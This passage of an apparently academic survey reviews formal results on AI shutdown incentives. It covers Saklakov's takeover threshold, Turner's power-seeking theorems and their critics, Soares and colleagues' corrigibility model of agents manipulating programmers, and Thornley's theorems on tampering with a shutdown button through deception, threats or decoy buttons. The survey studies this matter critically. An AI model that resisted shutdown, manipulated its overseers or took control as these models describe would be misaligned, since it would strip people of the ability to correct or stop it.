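The rule applies to the utilities of whole outcomes. The second row breaks it because subtracting 1 at each step of life lowers the utility of living forever by 10 but leaves the utility of dying now unchanged. The result is a different utility function, not the old one on a new scale. In the third row, both utilities fall by 10, so living is still better by 6. A designer who shifts the rewards without adjusting the utility of dying to match changes how much the agent values staying alive, perhaps without realising it.

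Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire, leading an agent to destroy itself once it becomes capable enough to do so. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. Goldstein and Robinson mention the same idea as a way to build the goal of shutdown more deeply into a machine.

AIXI can also underestimate its chance of dying. Suppose an agent assigns equal probability to two possibilities: its environment is perfectly safe, or it has a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step. After it survives 20 steps, the probability it assigns to the dangerous environment falls from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent, and its estimated chance of dying at the next step falls from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the environment is dangerous, nothing can correct this estimate, because the only decisive evidence would be the agent's death. Martin and colleagues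 prove that AIXI's estimate tends towards zero along the course of action it takes, even in a dangerous environment. Such an agent would have less and less reason, by its own estimate, to protect itself. It might still expect to die if it jumped off a cliff, because it has no experience of that action.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) doubt that the missing probability corresponds to death and suggest treating it as ignorance about what happens next. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50 per cent chance that the observations stop before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for a half, the second for a quarter and so on, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always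 choosing the risky action is worth 2/3.

If it means ignorance, a cautious agent might assume the worst about whatever it can't predict. The lowest reward in this example is 1, so even the worst continuation gives some reward. Always taking the risk is now worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it to playing safe. When 0 is a possible reward and none are negative, the two interpretations give the same values. Wyeth and Hutter also show how to assign utilities directly to histories that end, which lets a designer choose the value of death instead of accepting the one implied by the mathematics.

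### A threshold for taking over

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an agent that faces the same risk of shutdown repeatedly. It earns one unit of reward per step for as long as it runs, and people shut it down with probability p after each step. Once it is off, it earns nothing. It can remove the risk permanently by taking control from people, which costs it C units as well as that step's reward. If its discount factor is γ, cooperating forever is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)), while taking over immediately is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. It therefore takes over if C is less than

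C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk per step, C* is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the agent would give up nearly 49 steps' worth of reward to escape a risk that looks small. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, C* is about 3.74.

The algebra is correct, and it shows how a small risk adds up for a patient agent. But the first figure depends heavily on Saklakov's assumptions, including that every takeover succeeds and that being off is worth 0. Changing one assumption at a time and keeping the discount factor at 0.99 gives very different thresholds.

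| Assumptions | C* |
|---|---|
| Saklakov's example | 48.75 |
| A takeover succeeds 75 per cent of the time, and otherwise people shut the agent down | 24.0 |
| After shutdown, a successor produces half as much of what the agent values | 23.9 |
| The risk of shutdown is 0.1 per cent per step | 8.0 |
| There is no risk of shutdown | −1 |

Saklakov also claims that for almost all reward functions, an agent with no built-in aversion to taking power has a positive incentive to do so. This doesn't fit the formula. Even if C is zero, an agent facing a 1 per cent risk takes over only if its discount factor is above about 0.91, because a takeover uses up a step. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a 50 per cent risk, still with C at zero, the agent loses 0.33 units by taking over. Saklakov labels this case "indifferent", although the loss is a quarter of what the agent would get by cooperating.

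The general claim comes from Alexander Turner's theorems about randomly chosen reward functions, which don't by themselves show what an agent would lose by taking over. Thorstad also objects to using the theorems this way, because knowing what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values doesn't help much in predicting how it will behave with the values it has.

Assuming a fixed risk of shutdown is a bigger problem when Saklakov turns the model into a game. People can either trust the agent or shut it down first, and the agent can either cooperate or fight. Saklakov concludes that peace is unstable whenever the agent has an incentive to take over. But the calculation of this incentive assumes that people keep threatening to shut the agent down. If trusting it means leaving it alone, the risk is zero, and the last row of the table shows that the agent loses by taking over even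 when C is zero. Trust and cooperation can then be stable, as long as people can credibly promise not to shut the agent down, even though they might need to.

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) also criticises such models for commonly treating the chance of shutdown as given or as the result of short-term dealings between people and the AI. An agent might instead reduce the risk slowly, for example by moving industry into space until it no longer depended on anything people controlled. Saklakov's model, in which the agent either fights now or cooperates forever, leaves out such gradual options.

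### Three meanings of ignoring the button

An agent might ignore its off button by not trying to influence it, by planning as if nobody will ever press it, or by carrying on after someone has pressed it. Designers may want the first or even the second, but presumably not the third. *Human Control* (2023) helps to separate these cases by distinguishing a person's request that the machine shut down, the machine's decision to obey, and the shutdown itself.

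An agent that doesn't try to influence the button can still take it into account. If the greenhouse robot expects someone to switch it off at noon, it might water the tomatoes at eleven. The robot leaves the button alone because it can't influence whether the button is pressed, would gain nothing by doing so, or would have to give up too much.

An agent that plans as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button has no reason to resist shutdown, even if it values running very highly, because it treats the chance of shutdown as zero. Some designs achieve this by treating people's interventions as part of the agent rather than its environment, and others by adjusting the agent's utility function.

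An agent that ignores shutdown plans badly when interruptions are common. Suppose it can choose between a long job worth 10 units, which is worthless if interrupted, and a short job that is certain to produce 7. If the chance of interruption is 40 per cent, the long job is worth only 6 on average, but the agent chooses it anyway. It might also cut the shutdown button's cable if the cable were in its way, because nothing in its plans depends on the button working.

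Neither kind of indifference guarantees that the machine stops when someone presses the button. If the button cuts the power, the machine stops regardless of what it would choose. But if the button only sends an instruction to shut down, the machine will obey only if obeying has the higher expected utility at that point. Even if it obeys, the shutdown may be incomplete, because other machines it has already built may keep running.

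## Theorems about what most utility functions favour

Perhaps most expected utility maximisers resist shutdown, though not all do. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tests this by taking one set of values and counting the ways to rearrange them.

Suppose a robot must either shut down or stay permanently in a library, a workshop or a garden. Someone assigns the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four end states in some order. The robot cares only about where it ends up, so it chooses the end state with the reward of 4. If that is shutdown, the other three rewards can be arranged in 6 ways. The robot therefore shuts down in 6 of the 24 possible orders and stays on in the other 18.

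We can get the same result without listing the cases. If we take any order in which shutdown has the 4 and swap its reward with the library's, the robot prefers the library. Swapping with the workshop or the garden works the same way, so each order that favours shutdown yields three that favour staying on, and no two of these orders are the same. This argument also works in environments with too many states to list.

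### What the theorem requires

Turner and his co-authors make the argument about agents in Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent's actions move it between states, sometimes partly by chance, and it collects a reward in each state. An optimal agent maximises its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, so it is an expected utility maximiser whose utility function adds up the discounted rewards along a history. Turner and his co-authors fix the states and the possible moves, and ask what optimal agents would do under different rewards.

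They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there on average, across some range of reward functions:

power of *s* = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here γ is the discount factor, *V*(*s*) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only the rewards the agent can still influence, and the fraction converts their total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A permanent shutdown state has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state in which the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

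These figures depend on the range of reward functions. If we knew that the agent was rewarded only for being off, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore rearrange the rewards here too. They call one state more powerful "for most" reward functions if, in every family of rearrangements, at least as many favour it as favour the other state. They therefore don't have to decide which families are more likely.

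Their main theorem covers an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, which is the limiting case as the discount factor approaches 1. The theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes, such as staying in one room or going back and forth between two. If swapping some state labels turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards among states favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The theorem also requires that no state in these two sets appears in the agent's other worthwhile long-run outcomes.

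Such an agent therefore tends not to settle permanently in any one state if it could settle in others instead. A robot might still pass through the middle of a room on its way somewhere else, but it can't leave shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a situation in the video game Pac-Man where a ghost on one side is about to catch the player. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while escaping leaves thousands of possible futures. Most rearrangements of the rewards favour escaping, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

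How patient the agent is also matters here. Suppose the robot has to walk down a corridor to reach the library, workshop or garden, but can shut down immediately. If its discount factor is close to 0, it compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for standing in the corridor, and each is higher in half of the rearrangements. Turner and colleagues also prove a result that holds for any discount factor, but it requires symmetries that few environments have.

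An optimal agent won't always seek power, even as they define it. In one of their examples, the agent's first move gives it access to either three end states or only two of those three. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the move that keeps all three available leads to a state with power 3/4, while the other move leads to one with power 2/3. But the first of these moves is a detour unless the agent's favourite end state is the one that the other move rules out, so it is optimal with probability only 1/3.

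Turner and colleagues write that their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. They also note that most real tasks hide part of the environment from the agent, and that trained agents are rarely optimal. They conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Agents that fall short of optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They consider any procedure that turns settings, such as a utility function, into a decision. For example, a Pac-Man program might read a number from 1 to 6, let the ghost catch Pac-Man if the number is 1, and escape otherwise. Five of the six settings keep Pac-Man alive, even though the program doesn't maximise anything.

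The theorem depends on whether rearranging the settings can redirect the procedure from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that each of *n* different rearrangements turns every setting that leads to death into a permissible one that leads to survival, and that no two of the new settings coincide. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death. In the library example, *n* is 3. A program that walks into the ghost whatever its settings can't be redirected, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

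This version can also cover training, where the setting is the reward function and the outcome is the trained agent's behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli apply it to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must leave the first room to find most of the treasure. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave that room, whatever rewards its trainers assign to the treasures. A better algorithm might learn to fetch either a key from the first room or a sword from a later one. If its trainers give a higher reward for the key, the agent may never leave the first room, but if they swap the two rewards, it will leave.

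Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are easier to redirect in this way, so more capable agents would show stronger tendencies to survive and keep their options open. This is plausible if it means that a larger share of reward functions would produce those tendencies. But designers choose the reward function, and a method that can train an agent to pursue almost anything can presumably also train it to leave its off switch alone.

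### Deciding what to count

Whether most rearrangements favour survival depends on what is rearranged, as the first move in Montezuma's Revenge shows. The player has five actions. Suppose only climbing down the ladder keeps the player alive. If the agent attaches its values to the actions themselves, four times as many rearrangements favour some other action as favour the ladder, and the player usually dies. If it attaches them to the situations it can reach later, most rearrangements favour the ladder, because almost all of those situations require being alive. Turner and Tadepalli find agents that value the actions themselves less worrying but also less useful, because people mostly want machines that produce results.

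Utility over whole histories raises the same problem. Turner and Tadepalli's framework allows an outcome to be a whole history, but the count then depends on how many histories follow shutdown. Suppose an agent makes three choices with two options each, and the first is whether to shut down or carry on. Carrying on leads to four possible histories, while shutting down leads to only one if the history ends there. The shutdown history then has the highest utility in a fifth of rearrangements.

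But in a Markov decision process, a shutdown state is usually one in which every action leads back to the same state, so the agent formally goes on choosing actions that have no effect. If those choices are part of the history, four histories follow shutdown as well, so half of the rearrangements favour it and the tendency to stay on disappears. This fits the earlier proof that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories, because when every sequence of actions counts as a separate outcome, each sequence is ranked highest equally often.

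If it seems silly to count the ineffective choices of a machine that is off, we should also ask whether the agent cares about all the differences between its histories while it is on. Thorstad makes this point by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave, and each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the swapping argument implies that most reward functions favour going there.

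| What the agent's values distinguish | Ways to stay on | Ways to be off | Share of rearrangements that favour being off |
|---|---|---|---|
| End states | 3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Histories that end at shutdown | 4 | 1 | 1/5 |
| Histories that include actions after shutdown | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| End states, with nine in Dreamland | 3 | 9 | 3/4 |

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive options. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make machines harmless. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would value all dreams about equally because it would see that they are much alike. The second answer is more sensible, but it means that counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

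A defender could instead weight states by how likely training is to make an agent value them differently. People train machines to value a cured patient over a dead one, but hardly ever to value counting sheep over counting goats. This weighting would preserve the intuition that there is more to want from staying on than from being off. But the weights would have to come from evidence about training, and the swapping argument was attractive because it seemed to need no such evidence.

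### Goals that fit the training

Designers reward some behaviour and discourage the rest, so a trained agent's goal should at least fit what happened in training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examine whether the result about shutdown still holds when only such goals are considered. They define the training-compatible goals as all reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal.

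Several goals can fit the same behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour fitted the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar imagine that a trained agent enters an unfamiliar state, where it can shut down or do something else. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training. Training therefore doesn't restrict the rewards the agent assigns to those states, so swapping the rewards of any two of them produces another training-compatible goal.

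In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the reward for some other states repeatedly. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9 and it can stay in one of those states forever. Its visits then count for 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. If the reward is 30 for shutdown and 2 for the other state, shutting down is worth 30 and staying on is worth 20, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 2 and staying on is worth 300, so the agent stays on.

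A swap like this always turns an agent that shuts down into one that stays on if the discounted visits add up to more than 1. An agent that reaches a state on its third step and returns every third step has discounted visits that add up to about 3 with a discount factor of 0.9, but about 0.29 with a discount factor of 0.5. If *n* reachable states meet the condition, at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is at least three quarters of the goals with three such states, and at least 99 per cent with 99.

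The result also requires that no reward is negative. Suppose the agent can only shut down, for a reward of −2, or stay on in a state with a reward of −1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying on is worth −10, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes staying on worth −20 and shutting down worth −1, so the agent still shuts down. Krakovna and Kramar list non-negative rewards among their simplifying assumptions. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and that it is equally likely to learn any training-compatible goal.

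Thorstad disputes the assumption that all goals compatible with an agent's experience are equally likely. Suppose you come across an unattended albino snake. You have never been in this situation, but you have learned that stealing is wrong, so you will probably walk away. You could also steal the snake, kill it or use it to frighten children, but listing these options hardly makes you less likely to walk away. Under the assumption, the chance that you would walk away could be no higher than one half, and it would fall as the list got longer. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a system that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one.

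This seems a decisive objection to taking the fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) as a forecast. The result could still be useful, because training can fail to generalise, as it did in CoinRun. Suppose we are 90 per cent confident that an agent has learned to accept shutdown in new situations, and think that otherwise its goal might be any of the training-compatible ones. If three quarters of those lead it to avoid shutdown, the overall probability that it will is 7.5 per cent. That is far below 75 per cent, but it would still be alarming in a machine that could do great damage. This estimate depends mostly on the 90 per cent figure, though, which we would have to get from experiments.

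### Desires drawn at random

Another way to interpret "most" is to draw an agent's desires at random and ask how likely it is to make each choice. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow does this for an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. Her utility function assigns a utility to every way the world might turn out, and the draw doesn't favour any world over another. The utilities are independent of one another, and each is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it.

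Gallow accepts random desires for the sake of argument, but suspects that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than some arbitrary thing. He also describes worlds in enough detail to include which act Sia chose, so if she is calculating digits of π and could stop to seize resources, we shouldn't assume she is indifferent to the interruption.

In a single decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts that differ in their expected consequences, such as resisting shutdown and complying. In a one-off decision with more than two options, no act has more than a 50 per cent chance of being the best, because it would have to beat every alternative. Gallow also proves that when *n* acts are available, each has a probability of at least 1/2^(*n* − 1) of being the best, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four.

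Within those limits, Gallow finds that Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance. He proves this for desires drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). The expected utility of an act with many possible results is an average of many random numbers, so it is rarely very high or very low. Suppose one act has a certain result, and each of two others depends on the toss of a coin. The certain act has about a 37 per cent chance of being best, and each of the others about 32 per cent. An example of Gallow's with three acts gives 38, 33 and 29 per cent. This tendency doesn't clearly favour survival, because keeping a new and disruptive machine running might make the future much less predictable than switching it off would.

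Sia also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she will later choose between prizes A and B, and can first change her desires so that she is sure to choose A. If she keeps her present desires, she can have whichever prize she now prefers. Changing them makes sense only if she would rather get A with altered desires than get either prize with her present ones. If the values she assigns to these three outcomes come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. Gallow expects a similar tendency in many other decisions, but not all. For example, a machine that wants to press the left button as often as possible should press it even if doing so makes it want to press the right one.

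Lastly, Sia favours acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose she can take a prize today and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow, and so on for ten days. If all ten prizes come from the same distribution, today's has only a 10 per cent chance of being the best, so there is a 90 per cent chance that she waits. This can produce exactly the same probabilities as Turner's argument. For example, if shutting down leaves Sia nothing to decide, and staying on lets her choose between a library, a workshop and a garden, there is a 75 per cent chance that she stays on.

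Gallow and Turner disagree more about how to interpret this tendency than about the arithmetic. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with one chance in six of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing can lead to many further choices, so random desires are much more likely to favour it than the safe option. Preferring to keep choices open is therefore different from preferring to stay alive. In the shutdown example, the two coincide only because staying on keeps the choices open.

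Gallow finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. Some people reply that the drawbacks of getting these things would be so small for a superintelligence that it would surely take them. He answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small already assumes something about the agent's desires. That seems right for drawbacks such as a dislike of interruptions, but it is less convincing for the time and materials a job requires, which greater ability could reduce whatever the agent wants.

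### When options can be ranked by power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend what is right in the claim about power. He thinks the existing theorems assume too much about the environment and about how agents add up rewards. His own framework uses decision trees that branch at the agent's choices and at chance events, with each path ending in one of a finite set of outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random. Tarsney requires the draw to be symmetric, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes a function more or less likely, and regular, so that it doesn't rule out any region of possible utility functions.

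Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in this setting, but that this may be of limited use for prediction. He proves that no convergent instrumental goal, including power, can rank all the options an agent might face. In many situations, we would need to know something about what the agent wants before we could say which option gives it more power.

For example, suppose there are six outcomes, A to F. One option lets the agent choose A or B for certain. Another lets it try for C, D or E with a 60 per cent chance of success, and it gets F if it fails. If the agent values only one outcome, the second option is better in four cases out of six. If it dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with all the others, the second option is never better, and it is worse when F is the outcome the agent dislikes. Both kinds of agent treat the six outcomes symmetrically on average,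 so we can't use symmetry to determine which option gives more power.

Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. In the extreme case, an option that lets the agent bring about any outcome it likes is at least as good as every other option, whatever its utility function. This is stronger than a result based on counting utility functions, which covers only most of them.

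But it depends on the outcomes being the same however the agent reaches them. If one outcome is "people flourish and remain in charge", an agent can't produce it by taking complete control. So even an option that offers absolute power over the physical world would leave out an outcome the agent might want most. Gallow builds such differences into his worlds, which explains much of why he finds less convergence than Tarsney does.

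### From most goals to a particular machine

Even if the theorems are right about most reward functions, a particular agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad gives the example of someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making the person noticeably more dangerous.

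On this view, the theorems need a further premise about how easily training could have produced the rearranged values. Turner and colleagues more or less accept this. They say that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power if we know nothing else, but add that we do know designers usually try to specify good rewards. They worry that designers may still find it hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful kinds of power-seeking.

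Tarsney's version of the argument deals with the objection more directly. He treats convergence as a default tendency, which is dangerous because it is hard to be very confident, before a machine is first used, that training has removed it. This argument can hold even if some rearrangements are more likely than others, but it requires aligning a machine to be difficult, and Tarsney says it is unclear whether that is true.

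Seeking power in Turner's sense needn't be dangerous either. As Thorstad points out, an agent could want more power so that it can save whales. The theorem about shutdown may help explain why a machine already trying to take over would be difficult to stop, but it gives much less reason to think that a machine would try to take over.

Turner has since sharply criticised his own early work. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that maximising an objective seemed an unnatural way to think about producing the properties we want from advanced AI. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his original post about the theorems, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. Rewards change a network's behaviour,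 but the trained network need not be trying to maximise reward. His later paper with Tadepalli allows for this by treating the reward function as an input to training, but it leaves open which behaviour a given reward function will produce.

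## Theorems about agents with a shutdown button

Designers could choose a utility function that explicitly sets a payoff for shutting down when someone presses the shutdown button. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) looked for such a function in a very simple model and didn't find one that met all their requirements. They call a machine corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it, including attempts to turn it off.

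### Three steps and five requirements

In the model, the agent first takes an action. The programmers then either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which. The agent then takes a second action, which may be to shut down. It knows how its first action affects the chance of a press, and it picks both actions to maximise the expected value of a single utility function.

The programmers start with two utility functions. The normal one is a first attempt at describing what they want, and it may contain mistakes. The other rewards shutting down. They need to combine the two so that:

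1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. Any other agents it builds, including its successors, also obey the button.
5. In all other respects, it maximises the normal utility function.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to use the normal one if nobody presses the button and the shutdown one if someone does. The shutdown function gives a high payoff for shutting down and a low one for anything else, so an agent that sees a press will shut down. It would do so whether the two payoffs were 5 and 0 or 500 and 0. But when it chooses its first action, it compares the payoff for shutting down with what it could earn if nobody pressed the button, so the size of the payoff matters a great deal.

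Suppose an agent can give up some normal utility to make a press of its shutdown button less likely. Soares and his co-authors prove that the agent will do so if the payoff for shutting down is low enough (Theorem 1). They also prove that if the payoff is high enough, the agent will accept a similar loss to make a press more likely (Theorem 2).

For example, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button, and the agent earns 10 units if nobody does. By manipulating the programmers, the agent can change that chance to 10 or 90 per cent, but it then earns only 9 units if nobody presses the button. Let *x* be the payoff for shutting down.

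| First action | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the programmers alone | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*x* = 5 + 0.5*x* |
| Discourage a press | 0.1 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*x* = 8.1 + 0.1*x* |
| Encourage a press | 0.9 | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*x* = 0.9 + 0.9*x* |

The agent discourages the programmers from pressing the button if *x* is below 7.75 and encourages them to press it if *x* is above 10.25. Between those values, it does neither.

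The safe band is lopsided because manipulation reduces only the normal utility, which doesn't count after a press. An agent that encourages a press therefore usually escapes the loss. If it lost 1 unit whether or not anyone pressed the button, the limits under the shutdown inequality would be 7.5 and 12.5.

The band also narrows as the agent loses less by manipulating people. If it loses only 0.1 units, the payoff has to lie between 9.775 and 10.025. If it loses nothing, the payoff has to be exactly 10. More capable agents will presumably find manipulation easier, so designers would have to set the payoff more precisely just as mistakes became more dangerous.

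A payoff that is exactly right at first might not stay right. If the agent wins a lottery and can now expect 50 units from carrying on, a payoff of 10 is far too low, and the agent will try to prevent a press. After a run of bad luck, the same payoff may be too high. Soares and colleagues therefore consider a payoff that adjusts to keep the agent indifferent, but they find further problems with it.

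They admit that their description of manipulation is rough. An agent might spend extra effort making sure that a machine it builds obeys the shutdown button, which might reassure the programmers so much that they become less likely to press it. The agent would then have given up normal utility and made a press less likely without doing anything wrong.

### A preference about the button

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proves three theorems that apply to a wider class of agents than expected utility maximisers. The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The agent's choice changes only the probability of a press, so tampering with the button takes no time or energy that the agent could have used for something else.

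The First Theorem has six conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and uses these predictions to evaluate its present actions.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: if two histories differ only in whether the agent tried to prevent a press, tried to cause one or left the button alone, it values them equally.
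- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two prizes in a lottery, it doesn't mind when some of the probability moves from one to the other.
- Transitivity: the axiom of that name from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which rules out circular preferences.
- Better Chances: it prefers one lottery to another exactly when it would also prefer a higher chance of getting the first instead of the second.

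Suppose an agent meets all six conditions. If it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to cause one. The proof first uses the indifference conditions to show that the agent doesn't care about the act of tampering itself, so its three actions differ only in how likely they make the outcome it prefers. Better Chances then implies that it picks the action that makes that outcome most likely.

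An expected utility maximiser with a fixed utility function satisfies four of these conditions. The other two are extra assumptions. Backward Induction concerns how the agent plans, and indifference to manipulation concerns what it values, which expected utility theory does not specify.

### Discriminating agents

An agent could avoid tampering by never having a preference about the button, but the Second Theorem makes this difficult. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, so an agent with no preference between two lotteries must be exactly indifferent between them. Anything it prefers to one lottery it must then also prefer to the other, and anything it likes less than one it must also like less than the other.

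Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. In a short history, someone presses the button early, and in a long history the agent runs for longer. Either way, it discovers between 0 and 5 facts, which gives 36 pairs of one short and one long history. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer when two histories are equally long. Each short history can then tie with at most one long history, because no two long histories tie with each other. At most 6 pairs can therefore be ties, so the agent must have a preference in at least 30.

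The figure of 30 out of 36 counts possible comparisons and doesn't predict how often the agent will tamper with its button. If the agent faced only the 6 ties, it would have no reason to tamper. But a slight improvement in either history breaks a tie, as it did for the agent that won the lottery.

Thornley concludes that to be sure an agent won't tamper with its button, we must be sure that it violates one of the conditions. This is slightly too strong, because an agent could satisfy them all and never face a choice where it had a preference about the button. But counting on that would be unwise for a capable agent with a wide range of tasks.

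### Patient agents

Tampering usually does use up time and energy, and the Third Theorem allows for this. It represents a history by the utility the agent gets at each step, ending with shutdown if someone presses the button. It assumes Option Set Independence, Completeness and Transitivity, together with two new conditions:

- Pareto Indifference: two histories are equally good if they have the same utility at every step and any shutdown comes at the same step.
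- Patience: the agent would give up some utility at an earlier step to get enough extra at a later one, and it would refuse some early gains because they would reduce its later utility too much.

The conclusion is that the agent will sometimes give up utility early on to prevent a later shutdown, or to bring one about.

Suppose the fact-finder plans to discover 10 facts today and 10 tomorrow. It is patient enough to prefer 6 today and 16 tomorrow, and it would turn down 14 today and 4 tomorrow. Another option is to discover 10 facts today and then shut down. By Completeness, it likes either this option or its original plan at least as much as the other.

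- If it likes the original plan at least as much, it prefers 6 facts today and 16 tomorrow to 10 today and shutdown. It would give up 4 of today's facts to avoid shutting down.
- If it likes shutting down at least as much, it prefers 10 facts today and shutdown to 14 today and 4 tomorrow. It would give up 4 of today's facts to be off tomorrow.

The first result shows that the agent gives up 4 facts to get a day with 16, but we can't conclude that it would give up 4 for a day with only 10. Thornley gets a more striking figure by also assuming that the agent regards a day without discoveries before shutdown as no better or worse than shutting down immediately. Under that assumption, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will give up all 50 to stay on and discover the 101.

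More patient agents will give up more. Patience also helps make an agent useful, since most worthwhile projects take time to produce results. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law paper on interrupting AI systems, draws the same conclusion from the theorems.

### What each way out gives up

The theorems are useful to designers because anyone who proposes a solution can be asked which condition it violates.

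| Proposal | Condition it gives up | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent averse to tampering | Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The aversion may be too narrow or too weak |
| Adjust its utilities so that a press never matters | Option Set Independence | It may not care whether machines it builds obey the button |
| Remove its preferences between shorter and longer histories | Completeness | It may pass up long histories that would do more good |
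| Make it impatient | Patience | It neglects results that take time |
| Stop it looking ahead | Backward Induction | It can hardly plan anything |

The most natural choice seems to be training the agent to avoid tampering, by giving it less reward whenever it blocks someone's way to the button. Thornley replies that the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering it met in training. It could still mislead people, threaten them, build a decoy button or get another agent to block the way. Even a general aversion to tampering might be too weak if the agent found an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals.

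Soares and colleagues had already objected to penalties for deception and for blocking the button. A penalised agent still gains by influencing its programmers, so it has a reason to search for methods that the penalty doesn't cover. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would rather build an agent that never searches for such methods.

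The post *Only a hack can solve the shutdown problem* makes the difficulty precise. It assumes a complete list of the first actions that count as preventing or causing a button press, then picks the best action not on the list, judged by the normal utility function. Its own utility function gives 1 to histories in which the agent takes that action and then responds correctly to the button, and 0 to all others. An agent that maximises this function meets every requirement except the one about building other agents, which the post argues is easy to add. The same trick can fit a utility function to any behaviour. So the 2015 theorems can't show that expected utility maximisers are never corrigible.

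The post also proves that every solution has to depend on the list of ways to prevent a press. Suppose a method for constructing utility functions ignores the list, and the resulting agent chooses some first action. If that action is then added to the list, the method still produces the same utility function, so the agent takes a forbidden action. The proof is trivial, as the author says, but it shows why rearranging the normal and shutdown functions won't be enough. Designers have to supply information about what counts as interference, and nobody has the complete list.

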